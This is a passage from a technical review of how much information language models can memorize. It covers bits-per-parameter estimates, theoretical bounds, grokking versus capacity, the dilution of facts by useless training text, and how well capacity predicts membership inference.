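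Structure in the data also affects how researchers should count bits. If they count the two directions of each symmetric fact as independent, the total for a model that has learned the symmetry will be about twice the information it needed to store. A poorly tuned model that stored both directions separately would get the same total for the same recalled facts, but it would need more parameters.

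### A thousand parameters for a million labels

Mathematical results seem to allow far more storage than any experiment has found. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer can memorize one label for each of N input sequences with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that it needs at least about that many. By this rule, a million labels would take on the order of a thousand parameters.

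The proof assumes that the vectors representing different tokens are at least some fixed distance apart. Kajitsuka and Sato note that without such an assumption, a network needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to memorize any N distinct points. The number of layers in their network also grows roughly as √N. The length of the input sequences hardly affects the number of parameters needed, because attention layers can identify whole sequences with few parameters. Matching the sequences to their labels takes most of the parameters.

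The result doesn't violate the counting argument, because each parameter needs more bits as N grows. To store any possible set of N yes-or-no labels, the parameters must contain at least N bits in total. If there are only √N parameters, they need an average of at least √N bits each. For a million labels, that means a thousand parameters averaging at least a thousand bits each. Constructions of this kind divide the inputs into groups, write the labels of each group as the digits of one long number, and use many layers to read off the right digit.

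Kajitsuka and Sato therefore track both the number of parameters and the number of bits in each. If each parameter has only 16 bits, storing a million random yes-or-no labels requires at least 62,500 parameters. At fixed precision, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the amount of random information stored.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training can find them. In practice, networks seem to use little of the extra precision. When Morris and colleagues went from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, capacity rose by only 9%. Prompt tuning shows a similar gap. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a fixed transformer can memorize a dataset with a prompt whose length grows only as the square root of the total number of tokens. Yet their trained prompts stored less per parameter than any adapter they tested on the same model.

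Basareh and colleagues note that the square of log N grows more slowly than √N, the minimum in the proof. In their largest experiment, the layers had 4,617 parameters, well above the √N of 223. If their formula continued to hold, √N would exceed the layers' parameter count at about 680 million facts. This would not contradict the proof, which takes the input vectors as given. Basareh and colleagues train those vectors on the facts, so the token table can store information that the layers do not.

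## Do models generalize only once their storage is full?

Morris and colleagues claim that a model memorizes until its capacity is full and only then begins to generalize. If they are right, capacity also determines how much data a model needs before it learns general patterns. When they trained small models on growing amounts of web text, memorization peaked close to the capacity measured on random sequences and then fell.

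### The turn in held-out loss

In double descent, the loss on held-out data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as a model or its training set grows. The peak usually appears where the model can only just fit its training data. Morris and colleagues had an estimate of capacity, so they could locate this point in bits. They found that held-out loss began its second fall near the point where the information in the training data starts to exceed what the model can hold. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters holds 3.6 million bits. If a short sequence of text takes 240 bits to record, 15,000 sequences would fill the model, and the second fall should begin when the training set reaches about that size.

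Morris and colleagues suggest that a model whose storage is full can't store each example separately, so it has to share information between examples. Learning the grammar of Wang and colleagues' artificial language, for instance, saves 14.51 bits per string, or about 145,000 bits for 10,000 strings.

This explains why a full model would generalize, but not why a model with spare capacity would fail to. Learning the grammar lowers the loss on every string at once, whether or not the model is full. Wang and colleagues' larger models learned the grammar first and memorized strings later. An image classifier that could memorize 50,000 random labels also generalized well when it was trained on the true labels.

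Morris and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset size, so their curves don't show the order of events within a training run. A model trained on a small dataset may have generalized early in training, then generalized less well as it memorized the data.

### Two meanings of "grokking"

According to the abstract of the 2025 preprint, "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills. Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for something that happens within a single training run. As *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) describes it, a model first reaches high accuracy on its training data while its held-out accuracy stays low, and only later generalizes. The delay is long in the best-known examples.

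An appendix to the preprint cites a paper on double descent for the term, so Morris and colleagues apparently used it to mean the turn in held-out loss as the dataset grows. The abstract of the 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, omits the term but keeps the claim that models begin to generalize when they reach capacity.

### Memorization time and generalization time

Song and Ye tested whether capacity predicts grokking in the original sense. They trained small transformers to divide modulo a prime number p, where only remainders after division by p count. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 2 modulo 7, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The models trained on half of the p(p − 1) possible problems. A model can memorize the answers to that half, but it must learn the rule to answer the rest.

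For p = 113, the training half contains 6,328 problems. Song and Ye count about 6.85 bits per answer, as if the answers were random, or 43,300 bits in total. They also trained models on random labels carrying the same number of bits. They then compared the memorization time, which is the number of passes through the data a model needed to get 99% of the random labels right, with the generalization time, which is the number needed to get 99% of the held-out divisions right.

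The researchers estimated how full each model would be from their capacity figure of 0.785 bits per parameter, which they measured on six very small models trained on 1,000 to 9,300 random labels. That figure is low compared with other studies' estimates, but the division runs used the same dropout and weight decay as those six models.

Memorization time depended mainly on f, the fraction of a model's capacity that the labels would fill:

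memorization time ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1 f) passes

Doubling a model's size halves f. If f drops from 40% to 20%, memorization time drops from about 1,030 passes to 110. Each doubling also reduces generalization time, but only by slightly more than half. In this range, increasing model size therefore speeds up memorization more than generalization. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that larger models memorize random sequences faster.

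Song and Ye observed three regimes. The smallest models learned neither the training answers nor the rule. Somewhat larger models generalized immediately, with held-out accuracy reaching its threshold no later than training accuracy did. Still larger models fit the training data first and generalized after a delay.

Spare capacity alone was not enough to make memorization come first. The delay appeared only in models larger than the training answers required. With p = 107, the training answers contain about 38,400 bits. A model with 137,000 parameters could hold about 107,000 bits, nearly three times as many, but at least one of its ten runs still showed no delay.

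Song and Ye count a model size as grokking consistently only if all ten runs show delayed generalization. Across the ten primes they tested between 97 and 139, the smallest such size correlated closely with the size at which memorization and generalization times were equal (rank correlation 0.99). It was typically about 32% smaller, so comparing the two times predicts how the smallest size changes with the prime better than it predicts the exact size.

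### Room to memorize in theory and in practice

Having enough capacity for a set of labels doesn't mean that a model can learn them in a reasonable time. For the 6,328 random labels that correspond to p = 113, Song and Ye report these times, with two runs at each size:

| Parameters | Share of capacity filled | Passes to memorize 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 million | 4% | 17 on average |
| 146,000 | 38% | 814 on average |
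| 114,000 | 49% | 10,416 and 11,724 |
| 99,000 | 56% | more than 30,000 |
| 92,000 | 60% | more than 30,000 |

The model with 99,000 parameters has nearly twice the capacity it needs to store the labels, but had not memorized them after 30,000 passes. If such a model generalizes immediately on division, that is weak evidence of what it would do if memorization were practical. The 137,000-parameter model is better evidence, because the labels would fill only 36% of its capacity and the formula predicts that it could memorize them in about 640 passes.

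Song and Ye's accuracy measurements may also make memorization look slower than it was. They measured training accuracy with dropout on and held-out accuracy with it off. When they turned dropout off for both, models reached 99% accuracy on random labels two to fourteen times sooner, with the greatest difference in narrow models. Some of the small models that seemed to generalize immediately may therefore have fitted their training data first.

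Many of the delays are also very short. For p = 113, the shortest delay among ten runs of the 146,000-parameter model was three passes. According to Song and Ye's formula for generalization time, a model of this size learns the rule in roughly 180 passes, far fewer than the 814 it needed for random labels. The model probably didn't memorize all the training answers before it began to learn the rule. A delay this short more likely means that a partly learned rule worked slightly better on the training problems than on new ones.

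### A prime beyond which no model groks consistently

Song and Ye used formulas for memorization time and generalization time to predict what would happen with larger primes. For these predictions, they refitted the memorization formula to a narrower range of data. They estimated that generalization time is proportional to p^−0.45 × P^−1.11, where P is the number of parameters.

A larger prime means more answers to memorize, so a model must be larger before it memorizes faster than it generalizes. But larger models also generalize faster, and memorization always takes at least a few passes. The formulas therefore predict that, for primes above a certain threshold, generalization is faster at every model size. Song and Ye estimate this threshold at about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. At the threshold, memorization and generalization both take about nine passes, so any delay would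 be short.

The prediction was roughly right. As p increased, the range of model sizes that consistently grokked shrank, and none of the sizes tested at p = 193, 197 or 199 consistently grokked. But Song and Ye found five exceptions above p = 168, three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191. The exact limit is uncertain because it depends on extending the memorization formula to models much emptier than those used to fit it.

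The result also depends on the number of runs counted. At p = 197, a model with 3.3 million parameters showed a delay of one or two passes in each of its first five runs. Two of the next five runs showed no delay, so the model no longer met the definition.

Another test supports the general idea. When Song and Ye trained on 40% or less of the problems at p = 197, instead of half, consistent delays returned at some model sizes. Fewer answers take less time to memorize, so a model can again memorize them before it generalizes.

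### One threshold for speed and another for capacity

Evidence for speed also comes from a task other than modular division. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, gave a small transformer 100 items with yes-or-no labels, then repeated one item and asked for its label. The transformer could recall the label from training or copy it from the list, and copying also works for items it has never seen. The transformer memorized labels when the training data contained far fewer than about 10,000 different items, and learned to copy when the data contained far more.

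The network was not full at 10,000 items, since the part that memorizes showed no capacity limit in separate tests with up to 50,000. Nguyen and Reddy instead explain the threshold by learning speed. The time to memorize K items grew as K^0.7, and the time to learn copying grew in proportion to the list length, N. The two times should therefore be equal when K is proportional to N^1.43. When they varied the list length, they measured an exponent of 1.41. They note that capacity may still matter in other settings.

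*Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that small models learned arithmetic rules while larger ones memorized, and attributes this to the small models' limited capacity. But larger models also memorize faster, which could produce the same pattern.

The most direct test changes the speed of learning and keeps the model's size fixed. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from K different random processes. Each process has a table that gives the probability of every next state from the current one. A model can memorize the tables and identify which one applies, or it can estimate the probabilities from the current sequence. Only the second strategy works for processes that were not in the training data.

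The models memorized and did not generalize to new processes when there were fewer than about 94 processes, but generalized first when there were more. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of the general strategy, this threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of the process that generated each sequence, the threshold rose about tenfold. Capacity can't explain the doubling, because slowing the general strategy did not change the network's architecture.

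But Gibson and colleagues also found signs of a second threshold, at roughly 7,000 processes, which they attribute to capacity. A model trained on between 94 and 7,000 processes generalizes first but eventually memorizes if training continues. Above 7,000, it probably never switches to memorization. They inferred this upper limit from how much longer the switch took as the number of processes increased, rather than observing it directly, and a second method gave an estimate of about 5,000.

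### How far the results conflict

The results from Song and Ye and from Gibson and colleagues contradict the claim that models must fill their storage before they generalize, but they don't show that Morris and colleagues misplaced the point where held-out loss turns. Morris and colleagues compared models at the end of training, while Song and Ye measured how soon models reached a given accuracy. Learning speed could determine whether a model memorizes or generalizes first, and capacity could determine how much it has memorized by the end of training.

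The tasks also differ. Once a model has learned modular division, it can answer every training problem and gains little by memorizing them. But even a model with perfect knowledge of English can't predict every word of a web page, so memorizing the page still lowers its training loss. So a model trained on text for long enough may fill its storage whether or not it has already learned general patterns.

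An experiment on text could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train models of one size on datasets containing from a tenth to ten times as many bits as the models can hold, and record memorization and held-out loss throughout training. They would then repeat the runs with models that have the same number of parameters but memorize faster. Training the models on random sequences first might achieve this, since Nguyen and colleagues found that it speeds up the memorization of new random sequences. The researchers would also need to check that the extra training had not changed the models' capacity.

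Speeding up memorization should move the turn in held-out loss to larger datasets if memorization speed determines when it happens, and leave it at the same dataset size if capacity does. The measurements from early in training would also show whether models with unused capacity generalize before they memorize.

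## What random data leave out about real training

In a capacity experiment on random sequences, a model has nothing to learn except the sequences. Real text contains patterns as well as particular facts, mentions most facts only a few times, and surrounds them with material that the model doesn't need to store. A model trained on real text may therefore store much less factual information than a random-data experiment suggests it could, and it may store much more about some texts than others.

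### Patterns first, exceptions later

The clearest evidence that networks learn noise and real data differently comes from image classifiers. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, and on versions of the same data with random labels or with noise in place of the images.

In one test, researchers trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the networks got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. Some real examples are easy because they share a pattern with many others, but a network has to learn every noise image separately.

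In another test, the researchers replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training data, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks learned the shared patterns first and stored the exceptions later. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, offers a likely reason. Correctly labeled examples of the same class push the weights in similar directions, while examples with random labels push them in conflicting directions that partly cancel out.

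Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could reduce accuracy on random labels with little effect on accuracy on real images. A capacity test that uses dropout, such as Song and Ye's, may therefore give a low figure for a network that performs about as well on real data as it would without dropout.

Language models also seem to learn patterns first. The larger models that Wang and colleagues trained on an artificial language learned its grammar before they memorized particular strings. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) describes a similar result by Pan and colleagues (2025), who trained language models on 400,000 invented profiles. On people who appeared only four times in training, a model with about 253 million parameters reached about 40% accuracy, and one with 7.2 million got almost everything wrong. The wrong profiles were still grammatical,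 so the models had learned how profiles are written without storing the facts about these people.

### Fitting true and random labels

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured how many examples a network can fit perfectly. They trained a network on a small sample, and if it got every example right, they started again with a larger sample. They stopped when the network failed repeatedly. They also checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, to rule out failures caused by ending training too soon. Most experiments used a set of 20 million computer-generated images in ten classes.

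The networks fitted far fewer images with random labels than with true ones. This is compatible with a fixed capacity in bits, because a true label takes few bits to store once a network has learned to recognize the class. A larger difference between the two counts also predicted better generalization, measured as a smaller gap between a network's accuracy on training images and on new ones (the correlation was −0.93 for convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and −0.87 for plain MLPs).

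Other results are harder to reconcile with a single capacity figure, even for random data. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged classes to vary the number of possible labels, and found that random labels became easier to fit as the number of classes grew. A random label contains 3.3 bits with ten classes and 6.6 with a hundred, so a network that fits at least as many examples with a hundred classes as with ten stores at least twice as many bits.

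MLPs fitted more noise images than real images with true labels, while convolutional networks fitted fewer noise images than real ones. The researchers suggest that noise images are easy to separate because they lie far apart. Convolutional networks gain more from the spatial structure of real images, which noise lacks.

Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent or Shampoo fit more images with true labels than networks trained with other methods, but this advantage disappeared with random labels. Comparing training methods only on random data would not have shown this advantage. All these experiments used images or tables, so their numbers can't be assumed to hold for language models. But they show that the most a network can fit depends on the data and the training method as well as on its size.

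### Useful facts among useless text

In ordinary training data, the facts people want a model to know are mixed with many others, such as product serial numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of such a mixture with their invented biographies. One eighth of the training text described a fixed group of people, each of whom appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths described people from a pool of 100 million, too many for any to appear often. They counted only the knowledge the model stored about the first group.

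With 200,000 people in the useful group, for example, the model trained on 20 million useful biographies and 140 million useless ones. Each person in the large pool then appeared 1.4 times on average. (A footnote in the paper gives 0.2, apparently because it leaves out the factor of seven.)

The useless text reduced the stored knowledge by up to a factor of 20. The table compares each condition with a baseline of 100 exposures and no useless text, which gave about 1 bit per parameter. The values in the last column are approximate and calculated from that figure.

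| Useless text | Exposures of each useful fact | Reduction | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | none | 1 |
| Seven eighths | 100 | 20-fold | 0.05 |
| Seven eighths | 300 | 3-fold | 0.33 |
| Seven eighths | 600 | 1.5-fold | 0.67 |
| Seven eighths | 1,000 | 1.3-fold | 0.77 |
| Seven eighths, with useful text marked | 100 | 2-fold | 0.5 |
| Seven eighths, with useful text marked | 300 | none | 1 |
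| Seven eighths, about only 1,000 people | 100 | none | 1 |

More exposures recovered most of the loss relative to this baseline, but reaching 1,000 exposures in the mixed data took 80 times as much training as reaching 100 without useless text. Even then, the model stored only about 0.77 bits per parameter, compared with about 2 after 1,000 exposures to useful biographies alone.

The researchers marked each useful biography with a special token at its start, which reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. The useless biographies therefore seem to have slowed the learning of useful facts, perhaps because the model could not distinguish the biographies that would come up again. They can't simply have filled the model's storage, because the amount of useless text was the same with the token as without it. Useless text about only 1,000 people caused no loss, presumably because the model soon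 learned those few biographies and had little left to learn from them.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting the name of the source website, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of every training document. A model could then learn which sources contain facts worth storing, even if no one labels those sources.

The twentyfold loss may overstate the problem in real training. The useful and useless biographies had the same format, whereas an encyclopedia article and a product page differ in style and vocabulary. A model might use those differences to tell them apart. But useful facts may make up much less than an eighth of real training data, which could make the loss worse.

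### How much room is left for facts

Even if training goes well, a model also needs room for grammar, reasoning and everything else it learns. Guo and Li argue that the space left for random facts is "orders of magnitude smaller" than the number of parameters suggests. Write W for the trained weights, Θ for the structured part of the world, such as grammar and logic, and K for a set of random facts that are independent of that structure. Then

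I(K;W) ≤ I(Θ,K;W) − I(Θ;W)

The left side is the information the weights hold about the facts. It can't exceed the information they hold about facts and structure together, minus what they hold about structure. If the total were 3.6 billion bits and structure took 2 billion, at most 1.6 billion would remain for facts. Guo and Li expect structure to come first, because a common pattern lowers the training loss on far more of the data than a rare fact does.

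They also argue that training keeps the total information in the weights small. Several theories of generalization link good performance on new data to weights that hold little information about the training set. Common techniques, such as weight decay and stopping training early, also tend to limit that information. Researchers have also compressed trained networks heavily and shown that they must still generalize to some degree.

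The inequality is sound, but it doesn't give the size of the remaining space because Guo and Li measure neither term on the right. The argument from compression is also weaker for models that hold many facts. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cut the capacity of Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which had learned little besides biographies, by about two thirds. Weights can therefore hold a great deal of arbitrary information when the training data repeat it often enough. Guo and Li's argument is better evidence that ordinary training leaves much of this capacity unused than that the capacity doesn't exist.

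Guo and Li's main theorem describes what happens when a model has too little room to distinguish a set of true statements from a vast number of plausible false ones. To accept every true statement and only a fraction ε of the false ones, a model needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per true statement. That is about 10 bits if it accepts one false statement in a thousand, and about 20 if it accepts one in a million. If the model has less room and training minimizes the usual loss, the best strategy is to give high confidence to all the true statements and the same confidence to some false ones. Guo and Li saw this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained models that they fine-tuned on book identification numbers. A model with too little room for its facts may therefore produce confident errors instead of expressing uncertainty.

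### Storage for two-step questions

Capacity tests measure recall of one fact at a time, but some questions require two, such as "In which city is the headquarters of Anya Forger's employer?" If a transformer answers without first writing out the employer's name, it has to retrieve the employer in its earlier layers and the city in its later ones, so it can't use a fact stored only in the earlier layers for the second step.

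If a model had to use every fact as both the first and the second step of two-step questions, it might need two copies of each, which would halve the number of different facts it could hold. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston and Belrose, 2025) applies measurements of information content to such questions. In principle, a model can avoid the second copy by writing out the intermediate answer, because it then starts again from its first layer. A looped model could also reuse the same copy on its next pass through the layers. Bits per parameter measured on one-step questions don't show how many facts a model can combine to answer two-step questions.

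### Could a 7-billion-parameter model hold Wikipedia?

These effects are relevant to Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The claim depends on how much the model stores and how much the sources contain.

The model can hold the calculated 14 billion bits only if it reaches 2 bits per parameter, despite being much larger than any model tested. Each fact must also appear about 1,000 times during training, the weights must keep at least 8 bits of precision, and the training data must contain little useless text. With 100 exposures per fact, the total falls to 7 billion bits. If the weights are instead rounded to 4 bits after training, it falls to about 5 billion. With 100 exposures and training data that is seven eighths unmarked useless text, it falls to about 350 million.

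The estimate of how much knowledge the sources contain is rougher. Allen-Zhu and Li counted 4.5 billion words in English Wikipedia as of February 2024. For textbooks, they added up the catalogues of three large publishers, which list at most about 95,000 titles, and assumed 100,000 books of 160,000 words each, or 16 billion words. The claim holds only if these 20.5 billion words average less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each.

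Anya Forger's invented biography has 54 words and, in a dataset of a million people, contains about 55 bits, or roughly 1 bit per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would contain about 21 billion bits, more than the model could hold, but Wikipedia alone would contain only 4.6 billion. Real text could be less dense, because it repeats facts and includes some that a model can infer, though lists of dates and figures could be denser. The claim is therefore fairly safe for Wikipedia alone but uncertain with the textbooks included.

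The number of exposures is a larger obstacle. Many facts in Wikipedia probably appear there only once, so 1,000 exposures would take 1,000 passes through it, or about 4.5 trillion words. That much training is feasible. Morris and colleagues note that a recent 8-billion-parameter model, Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens. But the passes would have to use rewritten versions of the articles for the model to answer questions about the facts and not just recite them.

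In ordinary training, Wikipedia's 4.5 billion words would make up about 0.03% of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, although other websites repeat many of the same facts. In Li's test of obscure facts, the landmark model with 7.6 billion parameters could not give the year Hunan Normal University was founded. The claim is plausible for a model trained specifically to store Wikipedia, but it doesn't tell us how much of Wikipedia an ordinary model of that size has stored.

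### Predicting membership inference

Morris and colleagues found that capacity measurements can still predict how well membership inference works on models trained on real text. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. To do this, they chose a cutoff and classified every text with a loss below it as training data. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of texts below the cutoff that were training texts with the share of training texts that fell below the cutoff. In their tests, a score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect detection.

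A small training set leaves a model room to store a lot about each text, so the losses of training texts fall well below those of new ones. As the dataset grows, the same capacity has to cover more texts and the difference shrinks. Morris and colleagues found that the score follows an S-shaped curve, from nearly 1 when the dataset is small relative to capacity to 0.5 when it is very large. (The printed formula seems to have this ratio upside down, since with the fitted constants it gives a score of about 1 for an endless dataset.)

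They fitted the curve to their earlier experiments on web text, then used it to choose dataset sizes for two larger models, aiming for scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The table shows scores multiplied by 100.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted score | Observed score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 55 | 54.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 75 | 71.1 | 3.9 |
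| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 95 | 95.9 | 0.9 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 55 | 53.4 | 1.6 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 75 | 65.7 | 9.3 |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 95 | 98.0 | 3.0 |

Only two of the six predictions are within 1.5 points of the observed score, although Morris and colleagues describe them as generally that close. The average error is 3.2 points. The largest error, 75 predicted against 65.7 observed, is in the steep middle of the curve, where a small error in the estimated ratio changes the score a lot. On the fitted curve, a score of 65.7 corresponds to a dataset about 40% larger than the one they used. The curve still predicted the right order for each model's three results, and it was accurate to within 2 points for each model's largest dataset, the one closest to real training conditions.

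The test is evidence that success depends on dataset size relative to model size, but it is much weaker evidence for the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. Because the formula treats capacity as proportional to the number of parameters, a different figure would only change the fitted constants. A curve based on tokens per parameter would make the same predictions.

If the sequences were 64 tokens long, as in the earlier experiments, the largest dataset for each model had about 7 tokens per parameter, and the predicted score was already 0.55. The Llama 3 model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues conclude that, on the average text, this kind of membership inference does no better than guessing for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter.

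### Why a low average does not protect a single text

An 8-billion-parameter model that stores 3.6 bits per parameter can hold 28.8 billion bits. Spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, that is about 2 bits for each 1,000-token article, far too little to record its contents. But a model can store more about some texts than others. Suppose a 100,000-token novel takes 3 bits per token to encode using a language model that was not trained on it. Storing the whole novel would take 300,000 bits, or about one hundred-thousandth of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. The model could store many such books without noticeably changing the average.

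This unevenness doesn't show up with random sequences that all appear equally often. Morris and colleagues compared two four-layer models of the same size, one trained on 16,384 random sequences and the other on as many text sequences. The codelengths of the random training sequences formed a narrow bell curve that barely overlapped the curve for held-out sequences. For text, the codelengths were more spread out, with a long tail of high values, and those of training and held-out sequences overlapped much more.

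Part of this spread comes from some texts being easier to predict than others, which has nothing to do with storage. A cutoff on loss can't separate an easy text the model has never seen from a difficult one it has partly stored. Random sequences are all equally hard to predict, and the membership score on them never fell below 0.54, even for the largest datasets. A score near 0.5 on real text may therefore partly reflect the weakness of this test. Comparing the losses with those of a reference model would remove some of the differences in difficulty.

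The rest of the spread comes from uneven storage. The comparisons with reference models showed that text with rare words takes up more than its share of the storage. How often a sequence appears also matters, even when the data are random. When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on random sequences that appeared at very different rates, the models memorized them roughly in order of frequency, storing the common ones completely and many of the rare ones barely at all.

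Repetition can also make a text recoverable when the average suggests it should be safe. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, or 12.5 per parameter. At that ratio, the curve of Morris and colleagues gives a score of about 0.50. Yet after training on 16 copies of an invented biography, the model could fill in a missing detail almost every time. The results don't conflict, because Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from their training data.

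Popular books are likely to appear many times in web data, in full or in quotations. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cite reports that production language models can reproduce much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word, given only the first few tokens of the first chapter. Researchers therefore have to test a model on a particular book to find out whether it has stored that book.
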